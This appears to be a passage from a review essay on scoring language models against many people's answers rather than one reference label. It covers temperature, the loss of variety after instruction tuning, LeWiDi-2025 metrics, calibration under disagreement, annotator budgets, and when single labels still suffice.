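The runs used a temperature of 1.0, a setting that many researchers expect to produce human-like variety. Temperature controls how closely the random draw follows the model's preferences. If the top answer leads the runner-up by a gap *g* in log-probability, then at temperature *T* the runner-up's odds against it are

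odds = exp(−*g* / *T*)

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports gaps of more than 14. With a gap of 14, the program would choose the runner-up about once for every 1.2 million times it chose the top answer at a temperature of 1, and once for every 1,100 times at a temperature of 2, the highest that commercial services allow. The runner-up would be chosen often only at a temperature of about 17. This fits Brousse and Radpour's finding that the answers hardly changed when they varied the temperature from 0 to 2 for some of the sentences.

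They conclude that repeated runs of a model produce noise around a single fixed judgment, whereas the spread among people reflects real differences in interpretation. The claim about the model describes it well, but the claim about people goes further than their data. Participants apparently rated each sentence once, so the data can't separate real differences from slips and changes of mind, which must account for some of the spread. In the data behind *Item-Mean Surrogates*, by contrast, 2,057 people responded to the same 49 items on two occasions.

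### What instruction tuning does to variety

A different view of random draws comes from Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. They argue that a base model is a mixture of all the people whose writing it learned from. In their account,

P(reply | conversation) = sum over speakers of P(speaker | conversation) × P(reply | speaker, conversation)

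Each draw then amounts to choosing a plausible speaker and writing what that speaker might say. If someone in the conversation has called an evening meal "tea", speakers who call it that become more probable, and the model should keep using the word. Instruction tuning replaces this mixture of speakers with one assistant whose voice is consistent across conversations. On this account, repeated runs of a base model could stand for different people, but repeated runs of an instruction-tuned model could not.

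Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their tuned versions. This is better evidence about tuning than the contrast between ChatGPT and GPT-2, which also differ in size and training data. The models wrote the next message in conversations from five collections, including 1,024 conversations from Reddit, with eight attempts per conversation. On Reddit and two collections of chats with AI systems, the base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on MAUVE, a measure of how far two collections of text overlap, where 1 means they are indistinguishable. The tuned models scored much lower. They also assigned very low perplexity to their own messages and markedly higher perplexity to people's messages, while the base models assigned nearly equal perplexity to both.

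One conversation shows how the tuned models differ from people and base models. A person planning a day out had a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating and places that were careful about COVID. When asked how they were, the human and the base model both said they were fine. The tuned model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating, treating the list as instructions to carry out immediately.

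For every pair of models, the base version's eight Reddit replies also differed more from one another than the tuned version's did. This shows that tuning reduces variety, but the researchers had only one human reply to each message, so they couldn't tell whether base models vary as much as people do. The Provo Corpus allows that comparison because it has 40 human answers per context, and there the base models were far from matching people. A high MAUVE score doesn't show that a model matches human variation either, because a model can produce a realistic collection of messages overall and still give too narrow or too wide a range of replies to any one of them.

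The general pattern had exceptions. Kang and colleagues compared how often models and people performed acts such as making requests and giving information in conversations about booking hotels and restaurants. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B matched people's frequencies better than its base version did, although the two versions did almost equally well on sequences of three acts. Because base models sometimes wander off topic, the researchers had a base model write several candidate replies and a tuned model choose one without rewriting it. The combination was nearly as varied as the base model alone.

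Other studies also find less variety after tuning. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had base models and their official tuned versions write stories beginning "Once upon a time", and the tuned models' stories covered a much narrower range of meanings. Larger tuned models were generally less varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* finds that tuned models can still estimate how people's answers are distributed but don't reproduce that distribution in their own answers. Such a model might estimate that 60 people in 100 would choose one answer and 40 the other, yet choose the first every time it is asked to answer as one of the 100.

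*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) seems to contradict this. It shows mathematically that further training on examples is not biased towards either uniform or varied answers. After training on a limited number of examples, a model's answers can be more or less varied than the target population's, depending on the model and the data. In all of the paper's experiments, training on more examples from the target population brought the variety of the model's answers closer to that population's.

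The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on what the examples contain. Training that rewards one preferred answer concentrates probability on that answer, while training on many people's answers spreads it out again. The Provo experiment supports this explanation. Mistral-7B had already been instruction-tuned and began much further from people than GPT-2 did, but it came closer to them after training on everybody's answers.

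### Essays, stories and conversations

Instruction-tuned models also tend to write texts that resemble each other grammatically. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, compared seven such models with people in five registers: spoken conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, fiction and news. They asked the models to write a text for the situation of each human text, which they described by giving, for instance, an article's title or the topic of a conversation. They then measured 67 grammatical and lexical features, such as how often a text used the past tense, in 600 texts per model and register, and summed the features' variances.

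In four of the five registers, the models generally varied less than people. Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 8B were within the human range for academic writing, perhaps because researchers also follow strong conventions. In spoken conversation, the models varied more than people.

Greater variety did not make the conversations realistic. The models' overall distance from people was especially large in conversation, where all of them sounded less personally involved than real speakers. A model's texts can therefore vary as much as human texts, or more, and still vary in the wrong ways. The human texts also had many authors, and the total variance combines differences between authors with differences between texts by the same author. The study didn't include base models, so it can't show how much of the uniformity came from tuning.

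### Do models disagree about the same texts as people?

A model whose answers vary too little overall could still be useful if they varied most on the items that people disagree about. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, using 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five annotators had labelled each comment with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". The researchers collected 40 answers per comment from each of four instruction-tuned models, ten at each of four temperatures. They compared these models with a version of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, that had already been trained on this dataset.

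On a scale from 0 to 1, the divergence between a model's answers and the annotators' labels was 0.45 to 0.59 for the four general models and 0.30 for RoBERTa. The spread of the general models' answers to each comment correlated only weakly with the spread of the annotators' labels, at 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa. Raising the temperature reduced the divergence a little but did not bring any of the general models near RoBERTa.

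These figures have two weaknesses. With so few annotators per comment, the human spread is a rough estimate, and no model could have correlated with it perfectly. The researchers also seem to have drawn the comments from the whole dataset, so RoBERTa may have seen some of them in training. Not all of the divergence is about disagreement, since even where the annotators were unanimous, the general models had a divergence of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa.

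In a second dataset, people had rated how pleasant, exciting and controlling the emotion in a sentence was, each from 1 to 5. Qwen3-8B had the lowest average error against the mean human rating, so an evaluation that used only this measure would have ranked it first of the four models. Its error was low because its ratings stayed closest to the middle of the scale. They had standard deviations of 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for people, and they correlated less closely with the human ratings than the two commercial models' ratings did.

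*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) reports a similar result for judgments about people who use unconventional spellings. The models' ratings varied less than people's overall, and the degree of variation on individual items did not match people's.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They took yes-or-no labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes, from 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. The three researchers and 13 language models independently labelled all the texts, using the same written instructions. In the seven tasks on which the humans agreed best, their average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an agreement with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven tasks,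 the humans' agreement fell to 0.28, and the models' agreement with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44.

To see which texts were difficult, the researchers set one person's labels aside and checked whether the other two people agreed. In the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third person on 89% of the texts on which the other two agreed, and on 66% of those on which they disagreed. This gap suggests that people's disagreements depend partly on the text, because if they were slips that could happen on any text, a disagreement between two people would not predict how well the models matched the third.

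The models also disagreed with each other more on the texts that divided people. The chance that two randomly picked models (the same model could be picked twice) gave different answers averaged 0.075 on texts where the humans were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they disagreed.

Part of the disagreement came from vague instructions. After the researchers clarified the rules for one task, agreement among the human annotators rose from 0.27 to 0.64. These annotators had written the new rules and labelled the same texts before, which must have helped. But several of the models also improved, to between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

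Disagreement among models coincided with disagreement among people here, but hardly at all for emotions and spellings. Two differences may explain this. First, a yes-or-no question with written rules leaves less room for personal readings than a list of 28 labels, so people may have disagreed mostly about borderline cases that are hard for anyone. Second, the main comparison was between 13 different models, not between repeated runs of one. Nakamura and colleagues found that repeated runs can also indicate ambiguous texts, but that this works better for some models than for others.

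Language models seem to differ from one another in lasting ways. *Machine individuality* (2026) divided the variance in ten models' ratings of words in much the same way as the rating equation does for people. Individual models' distinctive ratings of particular words, which correspond to c, accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. A panel of different models is therefore closer to a panel of people than one model run many times is. But the study compared the models with average human ratings, so it can't show whether any model's unusual ratings resemble those of an individual person.

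### Readers who slow down by different amounts

Models can also be tested against how people read. Readers tend to spend longer on words they did not expect, so a model's surprisal should predict reading times. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) compared GPT-2's surprisal with people's answers as predictors of reading times on Provo, where a separate group of 84 people had read the passages while a device tracked their eyes, and on two other datasets. Although GPT-2 had reproduced the Provo answers badly, its surprisal predicted reading times better than people's answers did on four of six measures, and the other two showed no significant difference.

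One reason is that 40 answers are too few to measure small probabilities. A word that one reader in 200 would expect will usually have a count of zero, the same as a word nobody would expect, but GPT-2 gives each its own probability. Nair and Oh also found that GPT-2 benefits from distinguishing between words with similar meanings and between rare words. So a model can predict how long people take to read a text well even if it poorly predicts what they would write next.

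Developers train language models on many people's combined text, and researchers then usually compare the models with average human performance, treating differences between people as noise. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue that this overstates how general the match is and can make models seem more human-like than they are. They argue that researchers should treat the variation as something for the model to explain. Their paper is an argument about method and presents no new data on individuals.

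Haller, Bolliger and Jaeger (2024), in *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles*, did look at individuals. They used the reading times of 61 German speakers who had also taken 13 tests of vocabulary, memory, attention and other abilities. Surprisal came from five models, ranging from GPT-2 to Mixtral. In simplified form, they estimated

log reading time = word length and frequency + *b*₁ × surprisal + *b*₂ × (surprisal × reader's test score)

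If *b*₂ is zero, surprising words slow readers equally whatever their score. For most tests it was below zero, so people with higher scores slowed down less. The largest effect was −0.019, for a test of how fluently people read words aloud. For each standard deviation of surprisal, a reader one standard deviation more fluent than another slowed down by about two percentage points less. On one test of attention control, however, surprising words slowed high scorers more than low scorers.

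Haller and colleagues also split the readers at the median score on each test. Surprisal from all five models predicted reading times better for people with smaller vocabularies, and surprisal from two of the models also did so for people with lower scores on a second test of verbal intelligence. The researchers conclude that the models emulate readers with lower verbal intelligence. A simpler explanation is that people with smaller vocabularies react more strongly to unexpected words. Any reasonable measure of unexpectedness would then explain more of their reading times, even if the models did not resemble these readers in any other way.

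An individual's sensitivity to surprisal is also hard to measure. Haller and colleagues cite earlier work in which it was not very reliable from one test to the next. Their own data combine four sessions per reader, which reduces the problem. Many participants also had academic backgrounds, so "low" verbal intelligence here means low for a fairly educated group.

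## How is a model scored against many people instead of one reference?

A researcher who keeps every annotator's answer can test how well a model predicts the distribution of answers to an item, or how well it predicts each annotator's answer. LeWiDi-2025, a competition in "learning with disagreements" organised by Leonardelli and colleagues, tested both on the same data.

In soft-label evaluation, the model outputs a probability for every possible answer and is scored against the soft label, which is the share of annotators who gave each answer. In perspectivist evaluation, the model receives an item and an annotator's code and predicts that annotator's answer.

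The competition had four datasets. The first was the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, with its ratings from 1 to 6. For the second, MultiPICo, 506 crowd workers decided whether 18,778 replies on Twitter and Reddit, in nine languages, were ironic. About five workers judged each reply. For the third, a new paraphrase dataset, four annotators rated how closely the questions in 500 pairs from Quora paraphrase each other, on a scale from −5 to 5, and explained each rating. The fourth was the first round of inference labels and explanations from VariErr NLI, also by four annotators.

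### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

For irony and inference, where the labels have no order, the organisers used the Manhattan distance:

distance = sum over answers of |model's probability − share of annotators|

This distance is twice the total variation distance used for the Provo answers, so it ranges from 0 when the two distributions are identical to 2 when they have no answer in common. Annotators could choose several labels in the inference data, so the organisers treated each label there as a separate yes-or-no question and averaged the distances.

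The Manhattan distance doesn't account for how far apart two ratings are on a scale. If everyone answers 4, a model that predicts 5 gets the same score as one that predicts −5. For sarcasm and paraphrases, the organisers therefore used the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth spread along the scale, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the number of steps it moves.

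One pair in the paraphrase data was "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" The four annotators rated it −3, −1, 4 and 5. Their mean is 1.25, so a model trained on averages might put all its probability on 1. To match the annotators, a quarter of that probability has to move to each of their ratings, which are 4, 2, 3 and 4 steps away. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of steps, (4 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 3.25. A model that puts half its probability on −2 and half on 4 has a distance of (1 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.75.

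| Model's prediction | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on 1 | 2.0 | 3.25 |
| Everything on −5 | 2.0 | 6.25 |
| Half on −2, half on 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

No annotator chose −2, but the divided model still captures the main fact about this item, that two people saw a paraphrase and two did not. The mean is more than two points from each of the four ratings.

Earlier LeWiDi competitions scored models with cross-entropy, the formula Groot and colleagues used to train their models on everybody's answers. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped it because Rizzi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that it has several counterintuitive properties. Rizzi and colleagues found the Manhattan and Euclidean distances more suitable for two-label tasks, but warned that none of the measures they examined allowed fair comparisons with more than two labels.

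Lower cross-entropy is better, but it rises when annotators disagree, so a perfect prediction on one question can score worse than a poor prediction on another. If annotators split evenly between two labels, a model that predicts exactly this split has a cross-entropy of 0.69. If annotators are unanimous and a model gives their label a probability of only 0.6, its cross-entropy is 0.51. Cross-entropy is also infinite whenever a model gives no probability to an answer that somebody chose. On the alien question, this would happen to both the divided model above and the model that puts all its probability on 1.

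### Right answers from the wrong people

A model can predict the right distribution of ratings but assign them to the wrong annotators. The four annotators rated the alien question −1 (A1), −3 (A2), 5 (A3) and 4 (A4). Suppose a model predicts 5 for A1, 4 for A2, −3 for A3 and −1 for A4. Its predictions have the same distribution as the real ratings, so its Wasserstein distance is 0, but they reverse which two people saw a paraphrase and which two didn't.

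Perspectivist measures detect this. For labels, the organisers used the error rate, which is the share of annotators whose answers the model gets wrong. For ratings, they used the normalised absolute distance:

distance = average over annotators of |predicted rating − actual rating| / range of the scale

Here the range is 10, and the model is off by 6, 7, 8 and 5 points, an average of 6.5, so its distance is 6.5/10, or 0.65. A model that predicts 1 for everybody is off by 2, 4, 4 and 3 points, so its distance is 0.325. The model with the perfect distribution is twice as far from the individual annotators as the model that ignores their differences.

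A model that predicts every annotator's answer correctly also gets the distribution right. The top three systems in LeWiDi-2025 all predicted each annotator's answer and then counted the predictions to get a distribution.

### What the competition found

Leonardelli and colleagues report 15 participating teams, although their results list 13 teams and two baselines. The stronger baseline ignores the text. It gives every item the most frequent distribution in the training data, or gives every annotator the most frequent answer. These are the best scores on each dataset next to that baseline (lower is better):

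| Dataset | Distribution: best system | Baseline | Individuals: best system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Wasserstein distances are comparable within a dataset but not always between datasets, because the largest possible distance is 5 on the sarcasm scale and 10 on the paraphrase scale.

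Opt-ICL, by Sorensen and Choi, was the overall winner in both designs. They trained a large language model on more than 40 datasets with a lot of disagreement, then trained it further on each of the competition's datasets. To predict an annotator's answer, the system placed as many of that person's earlier answers as possible in the prompt, followed by the new item. When Sorensen and Choi removed parts of the system, they found that the annotator's earlier answers produced large gains, demographic information produced almost no gain, and the training on the 40 other datasets helped only with irony. The toxicity study by Orlikowski and colleagues had found the same about demographics.

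A much smaller system called twinhter, based on the 2018 language model BERT, was best at predicting individual annotators' labels in the paraphrase and inference data. It treated each text-annotator pair as a separate training example. Only four people annotated each dataset, and each labelled all 500 items, so the system had plenty of examples from each person.

The three leading systems for predicting individuals on these two datasets also used the annotators' written explanations. An explanation can reveal the label. For example, if an annotator writes that the two questions are about different things, the rating is probably low. To the extent that the systems used explanations of the items they had to predict, their scores overstate how well they would predict the labels of people who have not explained their choices.

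On the irony dataset, a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer was right for 68.4% of the individual labels. The winning system was right for 71.1% and was the only one to beat the baseline significantly. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the dataset may have too many annotators (506) to model. But the best system on the sarcasm dataset reduced the baseline's error by a third, even though that dataset has more annotators (872) and fewer answers from each (about 37 on average, compared with 186).

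The rating scale is a more likely reason for the difference. On a scale from 1 to 6, a system can improve its predictions by learning only that one person tends to give high numbers and another low ones. The baseline ignores this scale habit, b. A system has less to gain from learning such habits when the question is yes-or-no. To show that a system has learned how individuals read particular texts, a researcher would need a stronger baseline that predicts the average answer to each item and then adjusts it for each annotator's usual tendency. Without that comparison, the sarcasm result shows that annotators are partly predictable, but not that the system has captured c.

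Across the four datasets, four teams ranked above the most-frequent-answer baseline in predicting individuals, and five ranked below it. Some of those five had skipped datasets, and the organisers gave them the random baseline's scores for the ones they skipped. Nobody knows how low the error could go, because people don't always give the same answer twice and the competition used only one round of answers. All the annotators in the test also appeared in the training data, so the results don't measure how well a system predicts someone whose answers it has never seen.

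### Confidence when people disagree

The usual measure of a model's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy, is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the model's predictions into bands by the probability it gives its top answer. For each band, they find the gap between the average of these probabilities and the share of top answers that match the gold label. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each band.

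Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fails as a measure when people disagree. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) shows this with a hypothetical perfect model. Suppose that for every item, 60% of annotators choose one label and 40% choose another, and the model predicts exactly these shares. Its top answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is only 60%, so its calibration error is 0.40. To reduce the error to zero, the model would have to give the majority label a probability of 100%, as if all the annotators agreed.

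On the part of ChaosNLI that comes from SNLI, where each item has 100 labels, a model that output the share of annotators choosing each label had a calibration error of 0.25 when measured against the majority label. RoBERTa, trained in the usual way, matched the majority on only 74% of items but had an error of 0.14, so it looked better calibrated than the annotators' own answers. The comparison of GPT-2 with people on the Provo texts had the same flaw.

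An adjustment called temperature scaling then reduced RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03. It makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme by the same rule, whether or not people disagree on an item. The average total variation distance between RoBERTa's predictions and the annotators' answers fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. RoBERTa was badly wrong on fewer items, but it was also almost exactly right on fewer.

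Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model with the annotators on each item in three ways. They check whether the model's prediction has the same entropy (a measure of how evenly probability is spread) as the annotators' labels, check whether it ranks the labels in the same order, and measure the total variation distance between the two distributions. If annotators split 60 to 40 and a model predicts 40 to 60, the entropy matches, but the ranking is wrong and the distance is 0.2. A prediction of 90 to 10 has the right ranking, but its entropy is too low and the distance is 0.3.

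To estimate the distance a good model could realistically achieve, 20 of the 100 labels for each item were drawn and compared with the full set. Two such samples of people had almost identical patterns of error across items, and neither version of RoBERTa came close. Because the 20 labels are part of the 100, the human samples look slightly better than a fresh group of 20 would, but this effect is far too small to explain the gap.

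The approach treats annotators as interchangeable, since it assumes that each label on an item is an independent draw from the same distribution. It can show whether a model correctly predicts how divided people are, but not whether it predicts who disagrees with whom.

### How good is a soft label from five people?

ChaosNLI is unusual in having 100 labels per item. Most datasets have about five, and a share estimated from five people is very imprecise. If a share *p* of the population would give an answer, the share among *n* randomly chosen annotators has a standard error of

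√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Suppose 60% of people would call a reply ironic and 40% would not. The last column of this table gives the average Manhattan distance of a model that predicts exactly 60 to 40:

| Annotators | Standard error of the share | Chance of the wrong majority | Perfect model's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 32% | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2% | 0.08 |

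With five annotators, even a perfect model appears to be off by 0.33. The best system in LeWiDi-2025 had a distance of 0.42 on irony, with about five annotators per reply. We can't subtract 0.33 from 0.42, because replies that nearly everyone labels the same way have less sampling error than this example. But much of the 0.42 is probably noise in the soft labels, which no system could have predicted.

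This kind of noise affects every system, so averaging over thousands of items still allows fair comparisons in many cases. A worse problem with few annotators is that Manhattan distance may not give the correct prediction the best score. Suppose 90% of people would call a reply ironic. Five annotators will all call it ironic 59% of the time, and a model that predicts 100% then has a distance of zero. That model's average distance is 0.20, while a model that correctly predicts 90% averages 0.24. Understating disagreement can therefore improve a system's score.

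Cross-entropy does not have this defect, because on average it is lowest for the true probabilities, however few annotators there are. Replacing it removed the infinite scores and made a perfect match score zero, but lost this guarantee. The team PromotionGo trained its irony models to minimise Manhattan distance directly and tied for first place at predicting the distributions. Some of its success may have come from this defect. With 100 annotators per item, the defect almost disappears.

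### More items or more annotators?

A team that can afford 1,000 annotations could have one person label each of 1,000 items, or 100 people label each of ten. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulations to find out which is better for comparing two models. They based the simulations on five sets of real labels, including judgments of toxic comments, chatbot safety and offensive language.

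For each simulated item, they drew the probability that people would give each answer, then drew answers for the annotators and for model A from those same probabilities. Model A is therefore a perfect imitation of the population. Model B has some random noise mixed in:

B's probabilities = (1 − ε) × people's probabilities + ε × noise

If 80% of people would call a comment toxic, ε is 0.3 and the noise gives "toxic" a probability of 0.1, model B gives "toxic" a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. The researchers scored both models against the annotators and tested whether the difference was statistically significant. They repeated this for budgets from 100 to 50,000 annotations, with 1 to 500 annotators per item.

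The best design depended mainly on the measure. With ε at 0.3, these were the smallest budgets tested that could distinguish the models, with the number of annotators per item that gave the clearest result:

| Labels | Accuracy: annotations | Per item | Total variation: annotations | Per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
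| Offensive language | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

If the score is accuracy against the majority label, more items usually help but more annotators per item usually don't. More annotators per item help a great deal if the score compares whole distributions. Korn and Welty, two of the researchers behind these findings, advise in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that three to five annotators per item are often too few, that more than ten are often necessary, and that about 1,000 annotations can be enough. At the rate Nie and colleagues paid, 1,000 annotations would cost about $50.

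An earlier paper, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), similarly finds that collecting as many as 100 answers per item can make results more reproducible for the same total cost. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos recommend about 20 annotators for detecting polarisation, which is also well above common practice.

The general lesson is sound, but researchers should not copy the largest numbers in the table. At 120 annotations per item, a budget of 1,000 covers only eight comments, and at 240 per item, a budget of 250 covers one tweet. One tweet is enough in the simulation because B's noise comes from the same source for every item, so any item is fairly representative of the rest. Real models may handle insults well and irony badly, and a test with eight comments could easily miss one or the other. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only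 one kind of noise and did not collect new data to check their results.

In the simulation, the models also answered each item as many times as there were annotators. With one annotator per item, each model gave one answer, which reveals little about its probabilities. Some of the benefit of a larger group therefore comes from collecting more answers from each model, which doesn't require more annotators. A model that reports its probabilities directly would not need repeated questions, but the researchers note that their simulator doesn't cover this case.

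The repeated answers also explain why a larger group can make accuracy less useful. In simulations with 2,500 annotations based on the toxicity data and ε at 0.2, the perfect model had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one annotator per item, but only 23% of the time with 250 annotators for each of ten items. A majority vote over 250 of B's answers removes most of their noise, and two models tested on ten items will often tie.

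The advantage of large groups also depends on the statistical test. For total variation, significance tests worked best with dozens of annotators per item, but the confidence intervals around the scores were usually narrowest with one to ten. Since the simulated annotators are interchangeable, the study can't show how many answers a researcher needs from each person to evaluate predictions of that person's answers.

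### Does a different model win?

If keeping the disagreement never changed which model ranked first, a team that only wanted a ranking could save itself the trouble. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, compared majority voting with a method that keeps some of the uncertainty. Like Dawid and Skene, they estimate each annotator's response rates and the probability that a response is incorrect, partly correct or correct. They then keep those probabilities and calculate

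credit = sum over quality levels of (probability of the level × credit for the level)

If a response has a probability of 0.1 of being incorrect, 0.3 of being partly correct and 0.6 of being correct, and these levels earn 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively, its credit is 0.75. With a single label of "correct", it would have earned 1. A model's score is the average credit of its responses.

On three of four datasets, the new method ranked the models in the same order as majority voting. Two of those three datasets compared only two systems. The third was MT-Bench, in which 65 annotators compared the answers of six chatbots from 2023. Although annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of the 960 responses, both methods ranked GPT-4 first (0.791 under majority voting and 0.847 under the new method) and GPT-3.5 second (0.781 and 0.840).

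How the researchers counted ties mattered more for first place. Annotators could call two answers equally good, and when the researchers counted a tie as a win for both chatbots, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of GPT-4. The new method did make the MT-Bench ranking steadier. When the researchers randomly left out some annotators, a chatbot's rank had an average standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.26 under majority voting.

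On the fourth dataset, which compares six systems that summarise medical research, five of the six changed rank and a different system came first. But this dataset has only 39 responses and two annotators, with six responses for the old leader and five for the new one. That is too little data to draw conclusions from the change of leader, especially since the new method's rankings were less stable here than those from majority voting.

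STABLEVAL shares Dawid and Skene's assumption that each item has one true answer, so it doesn't test what happens when legitimate differences count. Bonagiri and colleagues themselves warn that models with this assumption could obscure genuine minority views.

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, did use the full distribution of answers. They studied 300 TikTok posts about a German state election, all of which the platform had removed. Annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about each post. They agreed well on whether a post was political and whether it concerned the state of Saxony, so the researchers scored models on these questions with F1 against the majority label. Annotators agreed less about whether a post was intolerant and about two kinds of entertainment. For these three questions, the researchers used measures such as the Brier score:

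Brier score = average of (model's share of "yes" − annotators' share of "yes")²

Each model was run five times. If all five runs answer "yes" but only three of five annotators did, the post contributes the squared difference between the two proportions, (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

Here are the scores for a question on which people agreed and one on which they didn't:

| Model | About Saxony: F1 (higher is better) | Intolerant: Brier score (lower is better) |
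|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 3B | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 0.84 | 0.20 |

The 7B version of Qwen was the worst of the six models on Saxony and the best on intolerance. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models do best where people agree but often do worse than medium-sized ones where people disagree. Most of the Gemma results fit that conclusion, but the medium-sized Qwen model led its family only on intolerance, and the largest did best on both kinds of entertainment.

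The comparison also changes both the question and the scoring method. A model can do well on the intolerance question and badly on the Saxony question, or the reverse, however researchers score it. The 7B model's errors differed even between the two questions on which people agreed. It answered "yes" too rarely when asked whether posts were political and too often when asked whether they concerned Saxony. Scoring the intolerance question against the majority label as well would have shown how much of the change came from the scoring method.

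The LeWiDi-2025 results allow a comparison on the same items, but only between the two designs that keep disagreement. The rankings were largely similar, with two clear exceptions on irony. DeMeVa, a language-model system that worked from ten example answers per annotator, tied for sixth place at predicting the distributions and for second at predicting individuals. The team BoN Appetit also tied for sixth on the distributions, well ahead of the baseline, but got 41.4% of the individual answers wrong. Giving everyone the most frequent answer would have got 31.6% wrong.

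## When is a single reference still the right choice?

Testing a model against many people's answers takes more annotators and more complicated scoring than testing it against one answer, and for some tasks the extra information is of no use. Some questions have one right answer, and some tests check whether a program follows a rule, whatever people think of the rule. Some linguists also hold that speakers of a language share so much that their differences hardly matter. People's answers also contain mistakes and prejudices that a model shouldn't learn.

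### Testing only where people agree

In Snow and colleagues' study, an expert labelled the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and the crowd workers outvoted the expert. Keeping both answers would have made the test worse, because the expert's label was wrong.

*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) proposes testing programs only on items that all the annotators labelled alike. In their model, every item is either easy or hard. Annotators always agree on easy items, and on hard ones they each flip a coin. Only the easy items belong in the test, but some hard items will be included because the coin flips sometimes all match.

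Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items with two equally common labels and agree on 900, which gives a kappa of 0.8. If they disagree only when guessing at random, their guesses should match half the time, so the 100 disagreements suggest that about 100 of the agreements were guesses too. That is 11% of the agreed labels, with an upper limit of 13.8% at 95% confidence. With five annotators, random guesses all match only one time in 16. If all five agree on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa will probably be about 0.64, below the usual threshold of 0.67, but at most 5% of those 660 labels are noise. The unanimous items in a dataset with a low kappa can therefore make a cleaner test than the agreed items in a dataset with an acceptable one.

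On the 900 items from the first example, noise of this kind alone could make two programs that are equally good on the easy items differ by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9% of the test. This limit is cautious, and the usual approximation for large samples gives about 16 answers, or 1.8%.

Real annotators also slip on easy items. If each misses 8%, as Nie and colleagues' annotators did, five people will all be right about an easy item only 66% of the time, and twenty people only 19%. A team that required a large group to be unanimous would throw away most of its good items. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman acknowledge that large groups would need a model that allows for such slips.

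Clean labels matter more as models improve. Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of a model's errors as going from 80% to 81%, but takes about a hundred times as much test data to detect. A few wrong labels in every hundred could easily hide a gain that small.

"What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?" distinguishes items labeled carelessly or under unclear guidelines from items on which annotators legitimately disagree, such as whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but many pedants and regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. If a test contains many such items, a model that has learned the majority's answers can outscore individual people, as can also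 happen on word similarity tests, and this can lead to false reports of superhuman performance.

Bowman and Dahl suggest two ways to handle ambiguous test items. One is to discard them. A multiple-choice test can still cover a debatable answer if the other options are plainly wrong, because any sound model should then choose the debatable one. The other is to keep the ambiguous items and either accept every answer that trustworthy annotators support or ask the model to predict how the answers are distributed.

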